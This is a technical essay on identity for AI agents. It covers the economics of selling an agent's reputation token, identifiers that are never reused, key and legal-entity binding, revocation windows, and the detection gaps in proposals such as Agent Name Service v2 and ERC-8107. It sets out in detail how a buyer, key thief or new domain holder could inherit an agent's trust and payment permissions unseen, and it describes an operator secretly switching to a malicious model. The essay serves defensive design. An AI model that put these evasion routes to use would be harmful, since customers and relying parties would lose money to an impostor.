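Suppose the owner of the $3,000 agent can sell its token at a price P, and customers don't notice. Keeping the token is worth $1,800 to the owner. A buyer who plans to steal once and throw the token away can make $2,100 and doesn't pay the $500, because that buyer never restarts. Any price between the two leaves both of them better off, at the customers' expense:

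fv/(1 − β) < P < θv

The cost of restarting kept the original owner honest, but this condition doesn't include it. With these settings, such a sale would be profitable for an agent of any size. The seller doesn't have to know what the buyer intends.

The 10% stake would no longer be enough, because at $10,000 of business the thief could still make $6,000, while the agent would be worth $5,700 to its owner. The stake would have to exceed about 14% to make the sale unprofitable. Making the transfer visible would also work if more than a seventh of the agent's business left as soon as the token changed hands, because the thief could no longer offer the owner enough. With these numbers, a warning that only some customers heeded would be as effective as a much larger stake.

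Sales can also move an agent to a more honest owner. An honest buyer who could earn an 8% fee would value the $3,000 agent at $2,400 and outbid the thief. Being able to sell also gives an owner a reason to behave well until retirement, because a buyer will pay for a good record. Without a buyer, a retiring owner has no future fees to lose and could steal in the last month.

### For and against saleable identity

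Quicknode gives two main reasons for making the tokens transferable. Agents change owners legitimately, for example when one company buys another, and existing wallets and marketplaces can already display and transfer this kind of token. Transferability also lets an owner move the token to a new address for safety while the principal stays the same.

The alternative is a "soulbound" token, which stays with its first owner. The argument for it is that a rating is evidence about whoever ran the agent at the time. Tarn's customers rated Tarn's prices, staff and honesty, so their ratings aren't evidence about a stranger who bought the token. If nobody could transfer the token, a new operator would have to earn its own ratings.

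But a soulbound token doesn't stop sales completely. Tarn could still sell the private key that controls the address, or the company that owns it, and the ledger would show no change. Forbidding transfers could therefore remove the only public sign that an agent has a new owner. A buyer of the key does run the risk that the seller kept a copy, which should lower the price and deter some buyers.

A better design would let the token be transferred but start a new set of ratings each time it changes hands, showing the earlier ratings as a previous holder's. An honest buyer would lose some of the purchase's value but could still point to the agent's history. Relying parties can already work out from the ledger which ratings belong to which holding period, and ERC-8107 proposes checks on inherited trust. But the ENS wallets suggest that few people will be protected unless their software does this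 by default.

Until that happens, the right choice for Tarn depends on what it is selling. The old ratings are still some evidence about the service if a competitor buys the whole business and keeps the people and systems behind the agent, but not if Tarn sells only the token. When Tarn retires the agent, it can keep the token without paying a renewal fee and update the registration file to show that the agent has stopped working.

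## Binding the agent to an identity that is never reassigned

Tarn Parts can't stop a phone company from reissuing its old number, or a stranger from registering its lapsed domain. It can arrange things so that little depends on who holds them now. That takes four decisions, in this order:

1. Give the agent an internal identifier that nobody will ever use for another agent.
2. Bind that identifier to a key that the agent holds.
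3. Bind the key to a named principal.
4. Treat the phone number, email address and domain as contact details only.

### An identifier that nobody needs to reuse

Internal identifiers, unlike phone numbers, need not run out. If Tarn's register gives each agent a random 128-bit number, it has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ to choose from. With n agents, the chance that any two get the same number is about n²/2¹²⁹. For a trillion agents, that is roughly one in 680 trillion.

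The calculation assumes that the numbers are random. Sakimura and Jay (2026), in *OpenID Connect Ephemeral Subject Identifier 1.0*, a standard for short-lived login identifiers, warn that numbers built from timestamps, counters or poor random generators can repeat across virtual machines or after a restart. Two users with the same number could then share one account. Tarn could cause the same problem by starting forty copies of its agent from one saved image, so its register should also reject any number it has already issued.

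### What sign-in services and cloud platforms already do

OpenID Connect, the standard behind many "Sign in with" buttons, calls the permanent user ID a subject identifier. *OpenID Connect Core 1.0 incorporating errata set 2* (Sakimura, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) requires it to be "locally unique and never reassigned". The ID is unique only within one provider, so two providers could both issue the number 24400320, and a website has to store the provider's name along with the number. The standard lets a provider give one person's old email address to somebody else, but it forbids websites to use an email address, phone number or username as a unique identifier. The websites that let newcomers into old accounts in the single sign-on tests were ignoring that rule.

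The standard identifies each provider by a web address, which is a weakness for small companies because they are more likely than Google to lose their domains. If Tarn ran its own sign-in service on its domain and then lost the domain, whoever bought it could set up a service at the same address and vouch for any of the old subject identifiers.

Cloud platforms have had to solve the same problem for their customers' accounts. In AWS, Amazon's cloud service, software acts under a role, which is an identity with permissions attached. An administrator can write a rule that grants access to another role by name. When the administrator saves the rule, AWS replaces the name with the role's unique ID, though it shows the name to anyone who views the rule. If someone deletes the role and creates a new one with the same name, the new role has a different ID, so the rule doesn't grant it access.

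AWS doesn't make this substitution when the administrator puts the role's name in a condition attached to the rule. It keeps the name as text, so a new role with that name gets the old role's permissions. Ananda Babu and Kandaswamy, in *Use user IDs in IAM policies for access control and automation*, give an example with people. John Doe leaves a company, the administrator deletes his account "j.doe", and Jane Doe later gets the same username. Where the company's rules refer to usernames, she also gets John's permissions.

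The safer design can lock out legitimate users. AWS re:Post's *Unable to access the S3 bucket after the IAM user was recreated* describes a customer who deleted a user, recreated it under the same name and found that the new user couldn't open a storage bucket. The bucket's access rule still held the old user's unique ID. The protection worked as intended, but it looked like a fault to the customer, and somebody had to edit the rule by hand.

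Google Cloud's *Delete and undelete service accounts* covers accounts that belong to software instead of people. An account re-created under a deleted account's name gets a new 21-digit ID and none of the old roles. An administrator who deleted an account by mistake can usually restore it within 30 days, with the same ID and roles, if no new account has taken its name. According to AWS's *Rename an IAM user*, a renamed user keeps its unique ID, and AWS updates the rules that grant it access. If Tarn renamed its agent from "invoices" to "billing", customers' permissions should also survive.

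*Security requirement*, in the documentation for Cedar, a language for writing access rules, says that rules must refer only to identifiers that are "unique, normalized, immutable, and non-recyclable", and that the readable name can go in a comment beside the identifier.

These platforms are starting to give AI agents their own identifiers. AWS offers a directory that gives every agent a distinct identifier in AWS's standard naming format. Role names use the same format, so before relying on an agent's name, a customer should ask whether someone can delete the agent and create another with the same name.

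### Adding a counter to a name that does get reused

Some names are too useful or scarce to retire. Tarn will want an "orders" mailbox for as long as it takes orders, and phone numbers are in short supply. The issuer can keep a holding-period counter that goes up by one with each reassignment, and relying parties store the pair (identifier, counter) instead of the identifier alone. Each pair then belongs to only one holder, even if the name is reassigned.

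Write C for the current counter of a name, p for the counter stored with a permission, and r for the counter in a request. The relying party accepts the request only if

p = r = C

Tarn gave the "orders" mailbox to a buying agent for one season and then to an agent that takes customers' orders. Suppose the signed sign-in message carried a counter.

| Date | What happens | Current counter |
|---|---|---|
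| 1 July 2026 | Tarn gives "orders" to the buying agent | 1 |
| 10 July 2026 | A wholesaler lets (orders, 1) charge Tarn's saved card | 1 |
| 31 October 2026 | Tarn retires the buying agent | 1 |
| 2 March 2027 | Tarn gives "orders" to the new agent | 2 |
| 9 March 2027 | The new agent signs in as (orders, 2) and tries to charge the card | 2 |

The wholesaler's permission is for counter 1 and the request has counter 2, so the charge fails. The new agent can still open its own account. If a forgotten copy of the buying agent starts running again on 12 March and presents its old pair, (orders, 1), the pair matches the permission, but the request fails too because 1 is no longer the current counter. The wholesaler's order history also shows which agent bought what, because last summer's orders are under (orders, 1).

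The forgotten copy could still have used the card between November and March, when the counter was 1 and nobody held the mailbox. Tarn can close this gap by raising the counter when the old holder leaves instead of when the next one arrives. The issuer must also keep the counter after it deletes everything else about the name. If Tarn wiped its records and started again from 1, the wholesaler's old permission would work for whoever held "orders" next.

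Google Cloud already does something close to this. For up to 60 days after an administrator deletes a service account, the rules that include it show its name and unique ID. Programmers also use this kind of counter against use-after-free bugs, which resemble recycled mailboxes. Each block of memory has a number that goes up when the system reuses the block, so a pointer with the old number no longer works.

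A date can serve the same purpose as a counter, as it does in the FCC's database of disconnected phone numbers. Callers already have a date in their records, but they would have to get a counter from the issuer when they first store the number, and ordinary phone numbers and email addresses don't come with one. A customer who saves a contact as "Tarn invoices" in a phone can't store a counter with it, so counters protect software but not people.

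The counter also doesn't protect against a hijack. The issuer doesn't know that the holder has changed, so the counter stays the same and the thief's requests pass.

### From the identifier to someone who answers for it

Anyone can copy an identifier into a message, so the agent also needs a key to sign with. Tarn's register records which public key belongs to which identifier. Each agent should have its own key. AWS uses a scale to rate how companies handle agent identity. At the lowest level, agents share keys, some roles serve both agents and people, and the logs don't clearly show which agent or person took an action.

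A separate identifier that survives a change of key is more practical than using the key itself as the identifier, because keys can leak or go missing and then have to be replaced. OpenID Connect has an option in which people run their own identity provider and the subject identifier is a hash of their public key, a short fingerprint that anyone can calculate from the key. No issuer can reassign such an identifier, but replacing the key changes it, and the permissions attached to the old one are lost.

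The register also has to name the principal, partly because somebody may have to pay a refund. The other reason is that an agent with a bad record can abandon its identifier and get a new one, even if identifiers are never reused. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, assume that attackers can register new identities and copy models at almost no cost. If every identifier leads to a principal, a customer can at least see that the new agent and the old one have the same principal.

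With these bindings in place, Tarn's phone number, mailbox and domain are only ways to reach the agent, and a message from one of them no longer counts as proof of anything. The same goes for a directory such as the Agent Name Service, a proposed way to look up agents by name. If Tarn changes its bank account, a text can tell a customer's clerk that new details are waiting, but the clerk's accounting software should accept them only in a signed notice that matches the key on file. A small customer without such software has only the number to go on, and is better off refusing to change bank details because of a text.

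### Binding to a legal entity

The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code that banks and regulators use to tell organisations apart. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), a non-profit, runs the system. *AGTP Binding to the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI and vLEI)* (Hood, 2026) proposes using the LEI for agents in AGTP, an agent protocol that Hood is working on. The proposal is an individual draft that no standards body has adopted. The owner field of an agent's identity record would contain the owner's LEI. The owner's own record could also list a domain, but only as a secondary identifier.

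An LEI in the owner field shows that the record's issuer named a certain company and that the company exists, but not that the company agreed to be named. LEIs are public, so a dishonest issuer could put Tarn's in the record of an agent that Tarn has never heard of.

The verifiable LEI (vLEI), a signed credential that a company gets from an issuer accredited by GLEIF, is meant to fix this. The company can then give its officers credentials that can show which person, in which role, authorised the agent. Hood's draft treats a broken chain of signatures, a revoked credential or a lapsed LEI as invalid. If the relying party can't reach the registry, the result is "indeterminate", and if it goes ahead anyway, it must record that it did.

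Companies have to renew their LEIs, as they do their domains, but a lapse does much less damage because nobody else gets the code. If Tarn's LEI lapsed, its agent would fail its checks until Tarn renewed it, but no stranger could pass them in its place. Whoever issues the agent's record can still change the owner field, and someone can still buy Tarn Parts itself, along with its LEI.

The main drawback is coverage. Companies usually get an LEI because financial rules require one, so a seller of tractor parts may not have one, and a person with a household agent almost certainly doesn't. In *When AI agents transact, who stands behind them?*, a post on GLEIF's blog, Kech (2026) argues that the law already assigns responsibility for agents, but that there is no way to prove at machine speed which organisation is behind one. That gap is real, although GLEIF has an interest in the conclusion.

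### Keys committed in advance

A decentralised identifier (DID) leads to a document that lists its holder's public keys. Some types of DID are made from a public key and controlled by whoever has the matching private key, which is how Ramil and colleagues describe DIDs in general. A did:web identifier is instead built on a domain name, and its document sits on that domain's server, so if the domain lapses, whoever buys it can replace the keys. Anyone offered an agent scheme that "uses DIDs" should ask which type.

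The most protective types make the holder commit to the next key before it is needed. KERI, the key-management system under the vLEI, works this way:

1. Tarn creates two key pairs. It publishes the first public key and a hash of the second, and derives the identifier from this first entry.
2. Tarn's agent signs with the first private key. Tarn keeps the second one offline.
3. To change keys, Tarn publishes the second public key, signs the change with the second private key, and adds the hash of a third.
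4. Anyone checking the change hashes the newly published key and compares it with the hash from step 1.

A thief who copies the first private key from the agent's server can sign messages as the agent until Tarn changes keys. But the thief can't lock Tarn out by changing the keys, because that takes the second private key, which the published hash doesn't reveal.

No issuer can reassign an identifier like this, but its holder can still transfer it by giving all the keys to a buyer, and the public history would look like a routine change of key. If a thief gets the second key, Tarn may lose the identifier permanently, because there is no one to appeal to.

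DIDs are most useful where the parties have no issuer that they all trust. Ramil and colleagues argue that agents need DIDs because central issuers can't keep up with agents that start, copy themselves and stop at machine speed on platforms that don't trust each other. But a central issuer doesn't have to register each agent. Tarn can number its own agents as fast as it likes, provided that relying parties have some way to check Tarn.

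### Permission for one agent, one task and a limited time

A delegation credential is a signed statement in which a principal allows a particular agent to do specific things for a limited time. In one of Ramil and colleagues' examples, a trading agent may make trades of up to $50,000 during one calendar year. The credential names the agent's identifier, so another agent that copies the credential can't use it without the first agent's key. The agent can't pass the permission on. The principal can give the same permission to a different agent, but only by issuing a new credential that names that agent, so nobody mistakes one agent for the other.

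Payment companies are building similar systems. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a user signs a mandate that either confirms one purchase or sets rules for later ones. GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) proposes Agent Mandate Credentials, which would link an agent's permissions to a company's vLEI. Agents will often work in groups and exist only briefly, so companies will need to issue and revoke these credentials frequently, sometimes in real time. GLEIF warns that a system could work poorly if every step needed a new third-party approval. It makes sense for an outside body to vouch for Tarn occasionally and for Tarn to vouch for its agents as often as needed.

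Products that claim to support such a standard may differ a lot. In March 2026, Vouched, an identity-checking company, donated its framework for agent identity to the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry body. The framework, now called KYA-OS, has three levels, according to the foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026). The lowest works with existing identifiers, such as those from OpenID Connect. The second adds full DID checking, delegation by credential, and revocation. A product at the lowest level could be safe if it uses the subject identifier, but not if it uses the email address, which can be reassigned.

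### Lost keys

Every scheme that depends on keys needs a way to replace a lost key. Sending a recovery code to the principal's phone or mailbox would undo most of the protection, because whoever acquired Tarn's old number could ask for a new key and take over the agent's identity. The same kind of weak fallback let attackers get around the carriers' PINs in the SIM-swap study.

Spare keys are a better answer, and the number needed for a recovery matters. Suppose each spare has a 5% chance of being lost and a 5% chance of being stolen in a given year, and that these events are independent. The rates are invented, but the comparison holds for other small rates.

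| Rule for recovery | Tarn can't recover | A thief can take over |
|---|---|---|
| One spare key | 5% | 5% |
| Any one of three | 0.01% | 14% |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 0.7% |

Requiring any one of three keys nearly removes the risk of loss, but gives a thief three chances to steal one. Requiring two of three reduces the risks of loss and theft to about a seventh. The advantage disappears if all three keys are in the same office drawer, because one burglary or fire then takes them all.

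Recovering as few keys as possible also helps. If Tarn's invoicing agent loses its key, Tarn can sign a new key for the same identifier, or retire the identifier and register a new agent. Neither needs a phone code, because the principal's own key supplies the proof. That principal key is then the only one Tarn can't replace by itself. If Tarn loses it, a person at the issuer should check Tarn's company records and speak to its directors. This will be slow, and a company whose invoices have stopped will press the issuer to hurry.

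### Tracking

An identifier that never changes also makes its holder easy to track. If Tarn's buying agent shows the same number to every wholesaler, the wholesalers can combine their records of what Tarn buys and what it pays. The loss of privacy would be far worse for a person whose agent books medical appointments and orders groceries.

OpenID Connect offers a partial remedy called a pairwise identifier. The identity provider gives each website a different number for the same user, for example by hashing the website's name together with the user's account number and a secret. Two websites can't use these numbers to match their records, but they also can't use them to warn each other about an agent that cheated one of them. The provider can still link all the numbers to the user.

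Even a pairwise identifier lets one website recognise a returning visitor. Sakimura and Jay's standard, which became final in October 2026, adds an ephemeral type of identifier that changes with every login and that the provider must never reuse. This works for proving that someone is over 18, but not for an account with a saved card, because the website can't tell that the customer has come back. An investigator could trace a complaint only if the provider had kept a record of which user had which identifier.

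Much of the conflict goes away because an identifier can be abandoned without ever being reassigned. A person who changes phone numbers to escape an abuser needs to be able to abandon the old number, but nobody needs the issuer to give it to a stranger afterwards. An agent scheme can likewise let people drop identifiers whenever they like and never issue the same one twice.

### Sales and mergers

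Companies are bought and sold, and a scheme that didn't allow for this would push people into selling keys privately. How the scheme should handle a sale depends on what is sold.

If a competitor buys all of Tarn's shares, Tarn Parts still exists, has the same LEI and owes the same refunds, so the agent's binding stays correct. But a fraudster could also buy a small company for its clean record, and the binding wouldn't show the change of ownership. Customers can use a legal-entity binding to identify whom to hold responsible, but not to judge whether the people in charge still deserve their trust.

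If the competitor buys only the agent and the customer list, the principal has changed. The old and new principals should both sign a record of the transfer, and the agent should get a new identifier or a higher counter, with a link to the old one. Customers can then decide which permissions to renew. When the principal changes, fresh authorisation is the safest of the options that the 2026 Singapore Consensus left open for an agent's credentials, because the customer gave permission to Tarn. The buyer will lose some business because some customers won't bother to renew.

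If Tarn merges into the competitor and ceases to exist, its LEI is retired, and the LEI record can name the successor. An investigator with an old invoice can follow that link to the company that took over Tarn's debts.

### Different software behind the same identity

An agent's identifier, key and principal can stay the same while its behaviour changes completely. Tarn might move the agent to a new model, rewrite its instructions or connect it to new tools. Ramil and colleagues describe a dishonest version, in which an operator builds a good reputation with one model and then secretly switches to a malicious one.

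The paper proposes recording a hash of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The hash can't replace the identifier because, as the paper notes, every copy of a model has the same hash. It is also hard for the public to check, because it describes the model that the operator says it runs, and the design deliberately does without the special hardware that could prove which model is running. A company like Tarn that rents a model over the internet probably can't calculate the hash.

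Their second check compares the agent's behaviour with its description. If the documents specify a reply within 200 milliseconds and the agent takes 220 over a month, the system flags the difference. Ramil and colleagues acknowledge that a busy server could cause this as easily as tampering. They would also monitor other measures, such as how often the agent refuses requests, but a careful cheat could keep all of these steady and change only the bank account on the invoices.

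The change matters less for accountability than for trust. Tarn owes the refund whichever model made the mistake, but ratings that customers gave the old version may not apply to the new one. A practical arrangement is to keep the same identifier and list each version of the model, instructions and tools under it, with dates. A customer with a lot at stake can then grant permission to one version and review that permission when the version changes.

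### What each scheme prevents

The table shows how each of these schemes handles the four failures that can follow a change of control, assuming that relying parties make the checks.

| Scheme | Inherited authority | Inherited reputation | Misplaced blame | Lockout | Who can still pass it on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number, email address or domain alone | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | The issuer, the holder or a thief |
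| The same, with a holding-period counter | Prevented after reassignment, not after a hijack | Prevented if ratings store the counter | Prevented if logs store the counter | Possible | The issuer, which must raise the counter |
| Never-reused identifier with a key | Only if someone copies or buys the key | Only if someone buys the key | Shows which agent, not who answers for it | If the key is lost | The holder, by handing over the key |
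| The same, bound to a company by vLEI | Only if someone copies the key or buys the company | Only if someone buys the company | Names the company | The company can approve a new key | The company's owners, by selling it |
| DID with keys committed in advance | A copied key works until the next change | Possible if the holder sells all the keys | Names nobody unless the holder adds a principal | Only if the next key is lost or stolen | The holder, by handing over all the keys |
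| Delegation credential | Ends when the credential expires | Not covered | Names who authorised what | The principal can issue another | The principal, by issuing a new one |

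## Detecting a change of control and revoking what it invalidates

Every scheme in that table can fail later, because somebody can copy a key, sell a company or forget to renew a domain. The harm depends on how soon relying parties stop trusting the affected identifier.

### Adding up the exposure window

The exposure window begins with the detection delay, D, which runs from the change of control until somebody who can act on it notices. The revocation delay, R, is the time it then takes to cancel the credential and for relying parties to find out. If the credential expires before then, the window closes anyway. With L for the time the credential still had to run when control changed:

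exposure window = min(D + R, L)

Suppose an agent makes 40 payments a day under one credential, and a dishonest person gets control of it.

| What the scheme does | Exposure window | Payments exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Catches the change and revokes within a day | 1 day | 40 |
| Checks every 30 days and revokes a day after finding a change | Up to 31 days | Up to 1,240 |
| Never checks; the credential lasts 90 days | Up to 90 days | Up to 3,600 |
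| Never checks; the credential lasts an hour | Up to an hour | 1 or 2 |

The last two rows assume the worst case, in which control changes just after the credential is issued. If the change is equally likely at any point in the 90 days, the average exposure is 45 days and 1,800 payments. A thief has no reason to keep to 40 payments a day, so the payment figures hold only if the credential itself sets that limit.

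Expiry also limits the window only if the new holder can't renew. A stranger who buys Tarn's domain can get a new web certificate within minutes, and a platform that renews every agent's credential automatically will also renew a hijacked agent's. The exposure then lasts until somebody notices and the issuer either revokes the current credential or stops renewing it and lets it expire, so the window becomes D + min(R, L). With hourly credentials, automatic renewal and a check every 30 days, the exposure is about 1,200 payments instead of one or two.

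### Short expiry or active revocation

Revocation works only if relying parties check for it. If a customer's software checks a credential's status once a week, it may accept a revoked one for up to seven days. Some software never checks, or accepts the credential when the status service doesn't respond. Expiry needs no lookup because the date is in the credential. In the study of certificates that outlived their domain registrations, certificate authorities revoked only 4.3%, so for nearly all the others the risk lasted until the expiry date.

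Short expiry makes the agent depend on its issuer. An issuer that is available 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. If those hours come all at once, an agent with a one-hour credential stops working for about eight of them. An agent that gets a one-day credential and renews it every 12 hours keeps working, because it always has at least 12 hours left. But the longer credential raises the exposure from one or two payments to up to 40.

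The credentials that an agent uses to sign in and pay can expire within a day, since software can renew them easily. Trust stored in other people's systems, such as a wholesaler's permission to charge Tarn's saved card, tends to last for months because a person has to approve each grant. Active revocation is the only practical choice for that kind of trust.

### Detectors for phone numbers and email domains

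Because phone companies report disconnections monthly and hold each number for at least 45 days, a disconnection should normally reach the FCC's database before a stranger can get the number. A caller who checks at the right time can therefore stop using the number before anyone else has it, whereas a detector that looks for the new holder can only work after the number has changed hands.

For SIM swaps, which the database doesn't record, some carriers let a bank or website look up whether a number has recently moved to a new SIM card. A long lookup period produces many false alarms, because honest customers change SIMs whenever they lose a phone, but a thief can wait out a short one. It is better to check whether the SIM has changed since the relying party last confirmed the customer in some other way, just as the FCC's database checks for changes since a given date. Suppose Tarn's bank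 confirmed the number on 1 June and a thief moved it on 9 August. On 20 August, a lookup covering the past three days finds nothing, but one that goes back to 1 June finds the change.

The Python Package Index (PyPI), the public repository for Python software, checks for expired domains. Someone who takes over a publisher's account through an expired email domain can publish malicious code under a trusted name. Willison (2025) recalls that this happened to the ctx package in 2022.

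PyPI now stops treating a publisher's email address as verified once its domain starts to expire, according to PyPI's *Preventing Domain Resurrection Attacks* (2025). It unverified more than 1,800 addresses between early June and mid-August 2025, and PyPI's year-end review (2025) still lists the periodic checks. This count is not a measure of prevented attacks, since most lapsed names attract no buyer and some holders renew late.

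PyPI's code rechecks any email domain that it hasn't checked for 30 days, according to Willison. That interval is short enough to catch a generic domain that goes through the full expiry process, because the last two stages before release together take 35 days. A domain that the registrar auctions early never enters those stages, and domains with some country endings may go through them faster. PyPI concedes that the rule "isn't a perfect solution", but an honest holder who renews late should only have to verify the address again.

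### How Agent Name Service v2 looks for a new holder

An agent registry can build this kind of check into registration. Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, propose that each agent's name combine a domain name with a software version number. A registration authority would then do the following:

1. Check that the applicant controls the domain, by asking for a particular file on its web server or a particular entry in its domain records.
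2. Issue an identity certificate for that domain and version. An ordinary web certificate covers the domain separately.
3. Enter the registration in a transparency log.
4. Require a new version number and a new registration whenever the agent's software changes.

Courtney and colleagues filed their latest revision with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, on 13 April 2026, and it expired on 15 October. It is an individual proposal that the IETF has not adopted. In June the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, announced that it intended to launch the service as an open standard. The project's website, Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, has a working registry and log that people can try, but still lists the specifications as drafts. Courtney works for GoDaddy, which sells domain names and would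 gain if every agent needed one.

The April draft has three ways to detect a new holder:

- The authority repeats the domain check whenever an agent renews its registration or registers a new version.
- A monitoring service watches the registrant, the party that the registrar's public record names as the domain's holder.
- If an operator registers an agent on a domain where a different operator already has one, the authority notices that the operator IDs don't match.

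Whichever of these detects a change of control, the authority must revoke the old registration and record the revocation in the log. The draft aims for monitors to notice changed domain records within 24 hours, and for a revocation to reach the lists of cancelled certificates within five minutes. Meeting both targets would limit the exposure window to about a day, or 40 payments, but the draft sets no target for noticing a new registrant.

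The design could do even better when a domain lapses. Under the draft, the authority is to revoke a registration when the domain check keeps failing. If the authority did so early in the planned outage, the revocation would come about six weeks before any stranger could register Tarn's domain.

### Where those checks fail

Courtney and colleagues call the domain "the agent's permanent address", but holders only rent domains. The draft suggests that scoring services could build an agent's reputation under its domain, so that the record survives software updates. A stranger who bought Tarn's domain could register an agent there and get a valid certificate and log entry. A scoring service that overlooked the revocation between the two registrations would credit the stranger with Tarn's record. An LEI in the registration would show that the company had changed, but including one is optional.

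The repeated domain check also happens too rarely to protect anyone by itself, so monitors have to watch for changes daily. The sample registration in the draft runs from 5 March to 5 October, and the industry limits on the lifetime of web certificates don't apply to the identity certificate. At 40 payments a day, a change of control could expose up to 8,560 payments over those seven months if nothing else caught it.

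Callers choose how much to check, and the draft names three tiers.

| Tier | What the caller checks | What a stranger with Tarn's old domain can do |
|---|---|---|
| Bronze | The web certificate | Get a valid one within minutes |
| Silver | Also that the domain's own records list that certificate | Publish a matching record, since the stranger now controls them |
| Gold | Also the entry in the transparency log | Fail against Tarn's entry, or pass with a new registration |

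A bronze-tier caller never sees the revocation, because the authority records it in the log and on its own list of cancelled identity certificates. Cancelling Tarn's old web certificate as well wouldn't help, because the stranger would have a new one. The silver tier adds nothing against a reassigned domain, though it would help against a forged certificate. A gold-tier caller can still accept the stranger's registration, so it needs to compare the operator ID or LEI with the one it saved when it first dealt with Tarn.

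The gold tier also has weak points. An agent may attach a receipt from the log to its description file so that callers don't have to contact the log. The receipt shows that the authority registered the agent, but not that the registration is still in force. Somebody who copied Tarn's key could keep presenting the receipt after the revocation, and callers wouldn't know unless they also looked up the latest entry.

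If the log is unreachable, the draft lets a caller fall back to the silver tier and record that it did so. But callers can find the log's address in a record on the domain, so a new holder of the domain could list an address that never responds. A caller that is about to pay should stop instead of falling back.

Some changes of control would trigger none of the three detectors:

- Tarn's owners sell the company. The registrant and the operator ID stay the same.
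- A thief copies the agent's key, which changes nothing in any public record.
- An agent platform reassigns an address. When a platform registers agents for its customers, the operator ID is the platform's. It could give Tarn's old address on its own domain to another customer, and the registrant, the domain check and the operator ID would all look the same as before.

The third case could become the most common, since small companies are likely to use whatever address their platform provides. It would show up only if the platform had filled in each customer's LEI, and few small companies have one.

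### When trust passes to the next holder by design

*ERC-8107* (Bryan, 2025), which was still under review on 1 December 2026, proposes a system in which a name's next holder automatically inherits its trust. Agents endorse one another on Ethereum using ENS names. If a farmers' cooperative endorses a wholesaler, and the wholesaler endorses Tarn's name, the cooperative's software can follow that chain and admit Tarn's agent to a joint purchase.

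The endorsements are attached to the name, so Tarn can change its keys without asking anyone to endorse it again. But whoever holds the name next gets every endorsement it has received and control of every endorsement made under it. Bryan recommends two checks and a time limit to reduce the damage.

The continuity check tests whether anyone has registered the name anew (renewals excluded) since the date of the endorsement. If so, the endorsement no longer counts, even if the same holder let the name lapse and registered it again.

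The liveness check confirms that somebody currently controls the name. Some holders keep their names in a wrapper, a program on the ledger with its own expiry date. A renewal that bypasses the wrapper extends the registration but not the wrapper's date, so a name can look recently renewed when nobody controls it.

The time limit for high-stakes endorsements is 90 days. This fits ENS's rules well, because nobody else can register an expired name during its 90-day grace period, so an endorsement made before the name expired will have run out by the time a stranger can register the name.

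None of these checks detects a sale made while the registration continues. Suppose the wholesaler endorses Tarn's name on 1 March for 90 days, and Tarn sells the name on 10 March. The liveness check passes because the buyer controls the name, and the continuity check passes because nobody has registered it again. The buyer can use the endorsement for 81 days, until 30 May, which is long enough for 3,240 payments at 40 a day.

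Bryan says that the continuity check concerns registration, not control, and asks endorsers to watch for transfers. This is difficult because a change of control may appear in any of four kinds of ledger event, depending on how the holder keeps the name, and a loss of control through expiry produces no event. The proposal therefore recommends looking up the current controller after any of these events.

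More simply, a relying party could save the controller's address with the endorsement and compare it with the current one before each payment. This would catch an ordinary sale but miss a sale of the key itself, and it would raise a false alarm whenever an honest holder moved to a new address.

Subnames that a platform issues have the same weakness as addresses on its domain. The platform can reassign a subname without the holder's consent, unless it has given up the power to do so. The new holder inherits the endorsements, and the continuity check detects no new registration.

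A check can also go out of date if a stranger registers a lapsed name before the payment is made. For names that end in .eth, Bryan solves this by having the software record the name's expiry date during the check and letting the payment through only if that date hasn't changed or the grace period hasn't ended. This works because nobody else can register the name until the grace period ends, and any new registration changes the date. Programs that don't run on a ledger can get most of the benefit by checking immediately before they pay.

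Each detector covers only some of the three routes.

| Detector | Reassignment | Hijack | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCC database | Yes | No | No |
| Recent SIM-change lookup | Usually, since a new customer normally has a new SIM | SIM swaps only | Only if the buyer changes the SIM |
| PyPI's expired-domain rule | Yes, unless the registrar sells the name early | No | No |
| Agent Name Service v2 | Yes for the domain, no for a platform's addresses | Only if the thief changes a record that monitors watch, or registers an agent | Sale of the domain, but not of the company |
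| ERC-8107's continuity check | Yes, except for names a platform reassigns | No | No |
| Saved controller address | Yes | If the thief moves the name | Yes, unless the seller hands over the key |

### The cost of false alarms

Stricter detection will stop more honest agents. Suppose a registry checks 1,000 agents every day and one check in 1,000 gives a false alarm, which makes 365 false alarms a year. If ten agents change hands that year, about 97% of the alarms are false.

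It can still make sense to act on every one. Suppose that failing to stop an agent after a real change costs 40 stolen payments of $500 each, or $20,000. Pausing an honest agent for a day costs $200 in late payments. Revoking its registration permanently costs $2,000, because Tarn would have to register again and ask every customer to renew its permissions. These amounts are invented, but they show how the choice works:

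| Response to an alarm with a 2.7% chance of being real | Average cost per alarm |
|---|---|
| Do nothing until someone investigates | $533 |
| Pause the agent while someone investigates | $195 |
| Revoke at once | $1,947 |

The best response to a suspected change of control is to pause the agent immediately and revoke only after someone confirms the change. Agent Name Service v2 has a similar rule for reports from monitors. The authority must not act on a single report from one monitor and must check the evidence itself. It then publishes a reversible suppression notice before it considers revocation, which is permanent. But search services act on the notice by dropping the agent from their listings, so a customer who saved the agent's address may never see the notice.

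In the example, requiring two monitors to agree would cut false alarms from 365 a year to about one every three years, if the monitors' errors were independent. The errors often won't be independent, because two monitors that read the same registrar's record will repeat its mistakes.

The draft has no such safeguard when a different operator registers an agent on the domain, since the authority must then revoke the earlier registration. Someone who used a stolen registrar password to control Tarn's domain for an hour could pass the domain check, register an agent and get Tarn's registration permanently revoked. Tarn could also cause this by switching agent platforms, because the operator ID would change even though Tarn was still the principal.

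### Retiring an agent in the right order

When Tarn retires an agent, it chooses the date, so it can cancel everything in advance. The order matters:

1. **Permissions.** Tarn cancels everything that lets the agent act, including delegation credentials, saved cards, bank approvals and roles on cloud platforms. This stops forgotten copies of the agent as well as anyone who has copied its key.
2. **Keys.** Tarn revokes the agent's identity certificate, destroys the private key and keeps the public one, which investigators will need to check old invoices.
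3. **Linked accounts.** Tarn closes every account that the agent opened, or moves its recovery settings to another mailbox and number.
4. **The identifier.** Tarn marks the agent as retired in its description file and registry entries, but keeps control of the phone number, mailbox and domain.

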